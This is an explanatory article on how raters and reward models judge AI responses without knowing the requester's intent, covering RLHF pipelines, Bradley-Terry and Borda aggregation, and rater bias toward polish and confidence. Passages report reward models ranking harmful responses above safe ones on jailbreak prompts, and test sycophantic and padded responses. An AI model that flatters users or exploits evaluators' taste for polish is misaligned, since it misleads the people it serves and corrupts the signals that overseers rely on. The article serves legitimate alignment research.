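# Rating AI outputs without knowing what the requester wanted

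## What does a rater see, and what is missing?

Developers of AI language models rely on ratings to train models to produce highly rated responses and to rank finished models on public leaderboards. To produce a rating, a person or another AI model reads a request and one or more responses, then records which response is better or how good each one is. Often, someone else wrote the request for their own reasons, and the rater sees only the text.

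The requester is the person who made the request and has the need behind it. An outside rater judges a response to someone else's request. The intent is what the requester wants the response for, including purpose, background and constraints, and the requester may state all of it or hardly any. Context is any information about the intent that a rater receives beyond the request itself, and in standard practice raters receive none.

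Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, illustrate the gap with the question "Is coffee good for you?" A rater who sees only the question has little reason to mark down a fluent answer about antioxidants and mental alertness. But if the requester has high blood pressure, which the rater cannot learn from the question, an answer that leaves out blood pressure fails them. A plainer response that first asked about health conditions would serve this requester better, but the rater might see it as hedging.

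A request is underspecified when its wording leaves open facts about the requester's intent that would change which response is best. Without those facts, a rater can still judge surface polish, which covers length, formatting, fluency, tone and confidence. But the rater cannot judge intent fulfilment well, which is how well the response serves the requester's actual intent, and may reward polish instead.

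### From a request to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with help from about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good responses to a set of requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same request, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and predicts a score. Finally, the team trained the language model on about 31,000 requests. This training adjusted it towards responses with high scores but penalised it for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The reward model scored all 256,000 responses in this last stage, without any human ratings.

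If the coffee question went through this procedure, the requester would type it, get an answer and move on. Later, a contractor would see the question with four candidate responses and might rank the piece on antioxidants first and the cautious reply third. The full ranking would supply six pairwise comparisons. The contractor's task would not include the requester's blood pressure, and no later stage would add it.

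To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, give it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(rA − rB)

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. In training, the choices are known but the scores are not, so the procedure adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. (Formally, it minimises the average of −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.) If four raters in five preferred the piece on antioxidants to the cautious reply, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm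 of 4, or about 1.4 points.

The score depends only on the text of the request and response. If a healthy student and a patient with high blood pressure send the same five-word request about coffee, the same response gets the same score for both. The patient's condition can affect the score only if the patient mentions it in the request.

Leaderboards apply the same formula with one score per model instead of one per response. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit Bradley-Terry scores to the visitors' votes and rank the models by score. On the site's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

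Some developers ask raters for scores instead of choices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model to predict the five scores directly, minimising the squared error. Scores record how good each response is, as well as which one is better. But they add no information about the requester, so a rater scoring helpfulness still has to decide whom the response is meant to help.

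Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an automated judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Wang and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 as judges to test the models they had trained. On MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 requests, it estimated the probability that the tested model's response was better than a baseline model's. For questions in mathematics, reasoning and coding, MT Bench also gives the judge a reference answer. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the 30 references written by an older GPT-4 were wrong, and replaced them. A wrong reference in mathematics can at least be detected, but the coffee question has no reference to check, because the right answer depends on a fact that only the requester has.

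Arena Hard, a third test in the same study, uses 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, where the people who typed them could vote on the responses. When the benchmark reuses these requests, an automated judge compares the new responses without input from the original requesters.

### What agreement between raters measures

Developers usually check the quality of ratings by looking at agreement, meaning how often raters give the same verdict. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Raw percentages flatter the raters, since two people who toss coins between two responses will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

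kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If raters would agree 50% of the time by chance and actually agree 73% of the time, kappa is 0.46. For marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version that counts large disagreements more heavily. Under quadratic weights, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

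Wang and colleagues raised agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.465 to 0.706. They clarified how raters should judge helpfulness when the instructions in a request are unclear, which bears directly on intent. They also removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings, so the gain from the clearer guideline alone cannot be determined. Dropping the responses on which raters still differed widely raised kappa to 0.791. About half of the ratings they collected were left out of the dataset.

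High agreement suggests that raters were careful, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood what the requester wanted. For example, if five raters all assume that a question about coffee came from a healthy person, they will agree with each other and all be wrong if the requester has high blood pressure.

### How often do requests leave the intent open?

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test language models. About 70% came from Chatbot Arena, and the rest from AlpacaEval, MT Bench and two sets of research questions, ExpertQA and KIWI. The team developed categories by reading requests, then had GPT-4o apply them.

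| Kind of request | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Allows several detailed responses | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
| Subjective | The answer rests on opinion or values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | Lacks information essential to a response | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | Has more than one possible meaning | What is a transformer? | 2% |
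| Closed-ended | Needs one specific, concise answer | What is the capital of France? | 27% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a request can have several labels. For example, the question about the best team is incomplete because it names no league, and subjective because it asks for an opinion. The figures depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the definitions, and the line between "open-ended" and "closed-ended" is not sharp.

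An open-ended request has many good responses, while the best response to an underspecified request depends on facts about the requester. The first row therefore doesn't show that the intent matters in three requests out of four. "Name some rare gems", one of the sample requests that Ouyang and colleagues print, is open-ended, but almost any accurate list would suit almost anyone who asked. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" is also open-ended, but a schoolchild and a pharmacist need quite different responses. The coffee question calls for a plain yes or no, yet the best answer still depends on a hidden fact.

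A second count by Malaviya and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often a missing fact would overturn a verdict. Three language models judged whether each request needed further context before anyone could respond well, and all three agreed that 1,881 of the 3,580 did, or 53%. The models then wrote follow-up questions for these requests, and the researchers kept only those that all three models considered important, an average of about nine per request. When 251 people checked a sample of 154 requests, the majority view was that about 76% of the follow-up questions were important. The 53% figure is therefore probably an overestimate of how often a missing fact would overturn a verdict, but the human check suggests that most of the gaps are real.

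Some of the missing facts concern the requester, such as age, location, profession or knowledge of the subject. Others concern the response the requester wanted, such as its audience, level of detail or format. Length can also be part of the intent, so a rater who doesn't know what the requester wanted can see that a response is long but can't tell whether it is too long.

The InstructGPT contractors reported far fewer problems. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test requests, and in a separate exercise marked about 8% of the requests used for the reward model as ambiguous. These requests came from other sources, so the comparison with 53% is loose, and the figures probably also measure different things. Contractors notice when a request makes no sense, but they have no reason to flag the coffee question, so the missing fact affects their ratings without their noticing.

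### Who writes the requests, and what do raters hear about intent?

In some datasets, the rater and the requester are the same person. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held conversations with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries rated replies to their own messages on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". MultiPref uses outside raters instead. It takes requests mainly from real chatbot conversations and gives each pair of responses to four raters, two of whom, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), hold a graduate degree in the relevant field.

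| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Who rated the responses | Instructions to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI customers (80% of the reward model's training requests) and contractors | Contractors | Infer what the writer intended; skip the request if the task is very unclear |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Choose the more helpful and honest reply, by your own idea of "helpful" |
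| HelpSteer2 | ChatGPT users who shared their conversations (over 95%) | About 1,000 outside raters | Score how far the response meets the user's goal; a clarifying question may be the best response |
| MultiPref | Mostly users of chatbots | Four outside raters per pair | Choose the better response or call a tie |
| PRISM | Paid participants | The same participants | No guidelines on what makes a response good |
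| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | The same visitors | Vote for the response you prefer; no rubric |

Ouyang and colleagues gave the fullest advice on guessing. For their final evaluations, they told contractors that a helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user "mis-asked it", and that responses should be marked down for assuming extra facts. For example, a model asked to write a polite reply to an email should not invent the excuse that the user is busy this week. Both rules are sensible when nobody knows the intent, but together they seem to favour the generic response, because one that assumed high blood pressure would break the second rule even if the assumption was right. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from an assistant, which substitutes the rater's needs for the requester's.

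The InstructGPT team warns that contractors may have misunderstood what a user intended, since they had only the text of the request to go on. The team also initially asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response.

HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale requires the rater to know the user's goal. A response earns a 2 if it partly helps but "misses the overall goal of the user's query/input in some way". Half of the requests in the InstructGPT reward model's training set were 64 tokens or shorter (roughly 50 words), and HelpSteer2's are also conversational and fairly brief, so raters often have to supply the goal themselves. About 29% of the HelpSteer2 samples are longer conversations, which should help because people reveal more of what they want when they follow up. But for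 licensing reasons Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's original replies with text from their own model, so the requester's second message may react to a reply that the rater never sees. The team acknowledges that this made some conversations inconsistent, but considers it a minor issue because raters can still judge the last response against the conversation as it stands.

Datasets in which requesters rate the responses they receive avoid the guesswork, but each request may not reflect a real need. The crowdworkers of HH-RLHF wrote messages because it was their job, and at one stage roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose not to define "helpful" and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of a common standard. When Anthropic researchers judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Some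 of that gap may reflect what the crowdworkers knew about their own requests and some may be carelessness, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

Both approaches remain in use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) continues the NVIDIA series with human ratings in several languages, whereas HelpSteer2 had only English. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had collected more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes the site as still having the person who enters the request cast the vote, choosing either response, a tie or "both bad". Researchers receive the requester's verdict but not the requester's identity or reasons, so a reward model trained on such votes has only the wording of the request to explain them. In PRISM, by contrast, Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the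 participant and, after each conversation, asked the participant what an ideal exchange would have looked like and what had been missing.

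## Why would not knowing the goal favour polish?

Raters don't have to be careless or easily impressed for a missing intent to push their verdicts towards polish. Sensible guessing can have the same effect. To see how, suppose that the value of a response to a requester is the sum of two parts:

value = fit to the intent + polish

Fit depends on who asked and why, while polish is worth the same to everyone. (This is a simplification, since some features, such as length, can belong to both.)

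Suppose either a schoolchild (intent 1) or a pharmacist (intent 2) asks, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" Response A is a simple explanation that suits the child. Response B is a technical explanation that suits the pharmacist, and it has a better layout. A response that suits the asker is worth 1 more than one that doesn't, and B's layout adds 0.2.

| What the rater knows | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
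|---|---|---|---|
| A schoolchild asked | 1 | 0.2 | A |
| A pharmacist asked | 0 | 1.2 | B |
| 55% chance of a schoolchild, 45% of a pharmacist | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |

An informed rater always picks the response that fits, because 0.2 of polish can't make up for a loss of 1 in fit. An uninformed rater must average over the possible intents. If p is the probability that a schoolchild asked, A is worth p and B is worth (1 − p) + 0.2, so the rater picks A only when p is above 0.6. If p is 0.55, the rater picks B even though the requester is more likely to be a schoolchild.

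Averaging over the possible goals multiplies the difference in fit by 2p − 1, so when p is 0.55 the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The difference in polish stays at 0.2 because B has the better layout whoever asked. When p is 0.5, the average difference in fit is zero, and any difference in polish decides the verdict.

An uninformed rater who maximises expected value chooses B, which averages 0.65, over A, which averages 0.55. No rule that uses only the text can do better. But B is the wrong response for 55% of requesters, and a rater who knew each requester's intent would average 1.09. Asking raters to be more careful would not close this gap, because they have made no mistake.

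The effect grows as a request becomes vaguer. Suppose the question could come from many kinds of people, with a 15% chance of a schoolchild and a 5% chance of a pharmacist, and that neither response suits anyone else. The expected difference in fit is only 0.1, so B gets the higher rating for its layout even though the schoolchild is three times as likely. For a request such as "What is the capital of France?", almost everyone needs the same answer, so the model predicts no effect.

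Averaging also favours generic responses. A response pitched between the two readers, with a fit of 0.7 for each and no special polish, has an expected value of 0.7. This is higher than the expected value of either A or B, even though the schoolchild would prefer A and the pharmacist B. If raters in an experiment choose generic responses, this does not show that they reward polish unless the experiment varies genericness and polish separately.

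The argument assumes that requesters get some value from polish. If they get none, a rational rater would ignore it, except as a sign of something else, such as the care put into the content. A preference for worthless polish would need a psychological explanation.

### What happens when the reward model cannot see the intent

Even if every rater knew the intent, a reward model trained on their choices would still have only the text as its input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as the requester's intent, the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was told to apply.

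A Bradley-Terry reward model provably combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response from the pool. One response gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses equally likely to be compared. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others, and that raters know the context and choose the response with the higher utility (its value to the requester) in that context. The proof uses the fact that, after fitting, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, apart from a small correction if the fitting procedure penalises large scores. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank the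 responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

Borda count can give a different winner from expected utility. Suppose that 70% of requesters are in context 1 and 30% are in context 2, and that three responses have these utilities:

| | Context 1 (70%) | Context 2 (30%) | Expected utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

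A response earns one Borda point for each rival it beats, weighted by how common the context is. B beats both rivals in context 1 and neither in context 2, which gives 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A beats one rival in context 1 and both in context 2, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. A has much higher expected utility, but the reward model ranks B first, with a Bradley-Terry score about 0.16 points above A's.

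The reversal happens because a comparison records which output won but not by how much. B's lead of 0.1 in context 1 counts as much as A's lead of 0.9 in context 2. If B's small lead came from tidier formatting and A's large one from a fact that the minority badly needed, the reward model would learn to favour the formatting.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves answers for the majority but leaves some low-income students without information they need to work out how to pay for college.

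Borda count can also differ from majority rule. In a variant of the antibiotics question, B is a well-written generic answer and C is a clumsy version of the same answer. Schoolchildren, who are 60% of the requesters, value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0.4. Pharmacists, the other 40%, value B and C the same way but A at 0. A has the highest expected utility and beats each rival in 60% of comparisons, but Borda count gives B 1.4 points and A 1.2. B leads because it is better written than C and so beats it in every comparison, while A's wins depend on fit and come only when a schoolchild is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that a reward model can get the order wrong even when the majority agrees with expected utility on every pair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists failure to choose an option that wins every head-to-head contest as a known defect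 of Borda-like training.

Without C in the pool, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this sensitivity matters for language models because they tend to produce many versions of one answer that differ only in wording, order or length. Each extra version of C would help B. They also repeat a classic criticism of Borda count, that it can favour bland options nobody minds over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject.

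Training can then magnify a small error in the scores. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. If β is 10, B's lead of 0.16 points in the first example would multiply its probability relative to A's by about five.

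Real reward models follow Borda count only approximately, because they learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise across requests. Many developers also reduce several raters' votes to a single majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts head-to-head victories. Copeland's rule would correctly put A first in the example with the clumsy answer, but it would still put B first in the 70/30 example.

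Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks responses by expected utility if the context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution (with a mild condition on its shape). Ordinary lapses of attention might roughly fit this assumption. Differences in intent usually don't, because the same fact about the requester raises the utility of one response and lowers that of another, so the shifts aren't independent. In the 70/30 example, moving from context 1 to context 2 raises A's utility by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5.

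They also prove that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical scores do better in theory. A reward model that minimises squared error, as NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model does, converges on expected utility if raters report the true utility in each context. Outside raters can't do that without knowing what the requester wanted.

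Informed and uninformed raters can therefore lead to different reward models. In the two-response antibiotics example, requesters voting for themselves would choose A 55% of the time, so a reward model trained on their votes would score A higher. Uninformed outside raters would all choose B, so a model trained on their votes would score B higher. B has the higher expected value, so it is the better choice here if everyone must get the same response. Serving both groups well would require a reward model that takes the context as an input.

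### Can a reward model detect that context is missing?

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

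Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide range of scores suggests that something outside the text affects how much people value the response. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect.

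The first test of the method used artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. One above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its expected value was still its own number. The ordinary reward model followed Borda count rather than expected value. For example, option 0.9 has a higher expected value than option 0.79, but its Borda count is about 0.5, against 0.89 for option 0.79. The distributional model correctly predicted wide ranges of value for the options above 0.8.

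The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward models were not told which criterion applied. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary requests.

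| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

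The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of the scores the model predicts for it. This caution produced the improvement, since without it both distributional models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the ordinary model did.

The method did detect the mixture of criteria. For the version with a mean and deviation, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on both together. For the other version, r² fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. But the researchers had created this hidden context by combining two sets of instructions, and requesters' intents are more varied and harder to separate. A low r² also doesn't identify what is missing. Caution could backfire when the missing fact is the intent, because a response that is ideal for some requesters and useless to others has a wide range of scores. For the antibiotics question,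 a cautious model would choose the generic answer over either tailored one.

### Why raters may lean on what they can judge

The averaging model describes an ideal rater who weighs every possible intent. Psychologists have found that people often do something simpler, which could lead them to favour polish more than the model predicts.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more, though the evidence for that difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1). Hsee argues that most people have no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover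 is bad. When an attribute is hard to evaluate, people give it less weight and rely more on attributes they can evaluate, even if these matter less.

Another of Hsee's experiments comes closer to giving a rater the missing context. Hsee asked 202 students about two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students were told that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw only one player, without further information, offered more for the 20-disc player. Others also read one sentence saying that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%, and they offered more for the 5-disc player, which had better sound, whether they saw one player or both.

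Hsee (1998) found that people judging one option at a time valued a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. A replication with 403 participants, reported in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), found the same effect in all three studies for which the paper gives figures. The effect sizes were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original. The replication found weaker support for the other half of Hsee's account, that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

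When raters don't know the requester's intent, how well a response fits it is hard to evaluate in Hsee's sense, while layout is easy. But Hsee's reversals appeared when people saw one option at a time, and many AI ratings compare two responses side by side. Seeing two dictionaries together helps because everyone knows that more entries are better. Seeing two answers about coffee may remind the rater that blood pressure can matter, but it can't show whether this requester has high blood pressure. Side-by-side comparison should therefore help raters judge fit less than it helped people judge dictionaries.

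Comparison seems to make automated judges favour polish more. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added features such as an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery to responses, and told the judges to assess only how well each response followed instructions. The judges changed their verdicts far more often when comparing two responses than when scoring each one alone. This contradicts a simple reading of evaluability, in which comparison always gives more weight to the attribute that is harder to judge. It fits the averaging model better, since the effect appeared even when the researchers had matched the responses in quality, so that they differed mainly in style.

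*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is more in line with Hsee. It found that automated judges came closest to human scores when the scoring guide described something visible in the text, as HelpSteer2's verbosity scale does. They did worse when the meaning of a score appeared to depend on outside knowledge, such as what to expect from people still learning English. The study could not rule out other causes, including a tendency to avoid top scores.

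*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012; first printed 2002) describes a related idea called attribute substitution. Someone who faces a hard question may answer an easier, related one without noticing. A rater asked how well a response serves the requester might instead judge how impressive it looks, or whether it mentions the keywords in the request.

Kahneman (2018), the online text of a 2002 Nobel lecture, describes a strict test of the idea. Participants read a sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who is tidy, unsociable and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another by how likely he was to be studying each. A third group estimated how many students each field had. The sketch fitted the smaller fields best, and participants had reason to think it unreliable, so the likelihood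 rankings should have leaned towards the larger fields. Instead, they matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. The participants who judged likelihood were psychology graduate students who knew enough statistics to do better.

The difference between substitution and averaging matters for AI ratings because it affects what happens once the rater learns the goal. An averaging rater knows the goal is missing and would make full use of it, whereas a substituting rater feels confident and has no reason to look for it. Kahneman adds that people who correct a first impression usually adjust too little, so some of the preference for polish might remain even after a substituting rater learns the goal.

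### What else could a missing intent do?

One of at least three rival predictions is that missing intent only adds noise, so that raters make more mistakes but the mistakes favour polished and plain responses equally often. This can't be true of every individual request. For the antibiotics question, the average uninformed verdict can't be right for both the child and the pharmacist, however many raters take part. The prediction could still hold across a large dataset if mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) offers some support from automated judges. Two models gave pairs of responses nearly equal average scores, 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, but when they had to choose a winner, their choice often changed when they repeated the comparison.

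Raters might instead assume the most common intent and judge as if they knew it. They would then serve typical requesters well and unusual ones badly, but would not especially favour polish. In the two-response example, such a rater would choose A whenever p is above 0.5, whereas an averaging rater needs p above 0.6. The two accounts differ more when B has more polish. If p is 0.7, raising the value of B's layout from 0.2 to 0.6 should switch the averaging rater from A to B, but should make no difference to a rater who assumes that a child asked.

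Raters who don't know the intent might instead be lenient, giving the benefit of the doubt to responses they can't fault. If every score rose equally, comparisons between responses would not change. Averaging, by contrast, predicts that withholding the intent raises the scores of responses that don't fit it and lowers the scores of those that do. Leniency can also occur together with a preference for polish. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), automated judges rating how relevant passages were to a search query tended to score too high, but they also marked passages down for being short when the meaning was the same. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference.

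| Account | Effect of withholding the intent |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Fit counts for less and polish counts as much as before |
| Attribute substitution | Fit counts for less and polish may count for more; learning the intent later corrects only part of this |
| Noise | Verdicts vary more, but fit and polish keep the same relative weight |
| Most common intent | Scores match those of raters who were told the most common intent |
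| Leniency | Scores rise, including those of responses that don't fit |

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to vary fit and polish independently by including, for each intent, one polished and one plain response that suit it. They would also need to know how common each intent is among the people who send the request. They would randomly assign raters to learn one of the intents or none, and collect both scores and choices, since choices alone may not reveal leniency. Different people should rate with and without the intent because, as Kahneman warns, someone who sees every version of a problem can tell from the changes which factors are supposed to matter.

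The analysis should also use the individual ratings, not just the scores of a reward model trained on them. A reward model can favour the majority's intent even when every rater knew what the requester wanted, so you can't tell from its scores alone whether the raters were guessing.

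## How strongly do length, formatting and confidence sway ratings?

If raters favour polished responses even when they know the requester's intent, a polished response ranking first is weak evidence that missing intent affected the ratings. The strength of the preference for polish varies a lot by feature and by rater. People tend to trust a confident tone and to like lists, but they often reject padding. Reward models and many automated judges favour padding, though some newer judges mostly do not.

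Raters are right to reward polish when the requester wants it, because it is then part of fulfilling the request as intended. Someone who asks for a cover letter needs fluent prose, and someone cooking from a recipe is better off with numbered steps. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to such preferences, using 1,097 tasks with four responses each in different styles. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response in about 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

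Polish can also be fair evidence of qualities the rater can't easily check. A writer who takes care over layout may also take care over facts, and a longer answer usually contains more information. Raters who use these clues will do better than those who ignore them, as long as the clues are reliable for the responses they are rating.

Polish misleads raters when it doesn't reflect quality, as in a padded answer or a confident false one. The same feature can be good evidence in one dataset and misleading in another. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, true answers tend to contain hedges and denials, while false answers tend to be bare positive claims. A judge could therefore score well just by rewarding caution. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) rewrites the answers to swap the styles of the true and false ones, and rewarding caution then misleads the judge.

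### Does a confident tone hide errors?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared overall ratings with the errors in the responses. One group of crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. The 900 responses were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models.

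The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the requester's material lowered it much less. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. Chance-corrected agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. This fits Hsee's finding that people give less weight to what they find hard to evaluate.

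In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
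| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. Tone therefore reversed the accuracy ranking of the two groups rather than just adding noise to the ratings.

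The researchers' figures are rough. They checked 300 responses, about 60 for each of five versions (the other two varied the complexity of the language), and they knew what they were testing for. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong. The table excludes refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses.

Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness ratings from a third group of crowdworkers. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raises scores by that much, because better responses may also sound more assertive.

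General impressions seem to affect specific judgements too. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Specific judgements can also influence the overall score, since crowdworkers who had to look for errors first gave scores that tracked the errors more closely. A checklist may therefore reduce the effect of polish.

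### What happens when only the style changes?

An instruction to sound confident can change what a response claims as well as its tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature at a time. GPT-4o answered a request, then rewrote its answer to add the feature, for example by making the answer longer while changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would apply to both.

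They did this for five features, with 100 requests each:

- **Length:** extra words without extra substance.
- **Structure:** lists in place of continuous prose.
- **Jargon:** technical terms in place of everyday ones.
- **Sycophancy:** agreement with the user's views and wording.
- **Vagueness:** many broad claims in place of a few specific ones, at about the same length.

The requests used to study length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. To study sycophancy, the researchers generated requests containing an opinion that a response could agree with, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They studied vagueness using research questions about language technology, most of them written by people.

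Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. These judges were paid participants from the US and UK, except on the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because the questions needed expertise. Four reward models and three automated judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

| Feature added | Reward models preferred the altered version | People preferred the altered version |
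|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often as the reward models |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often than the reward models |

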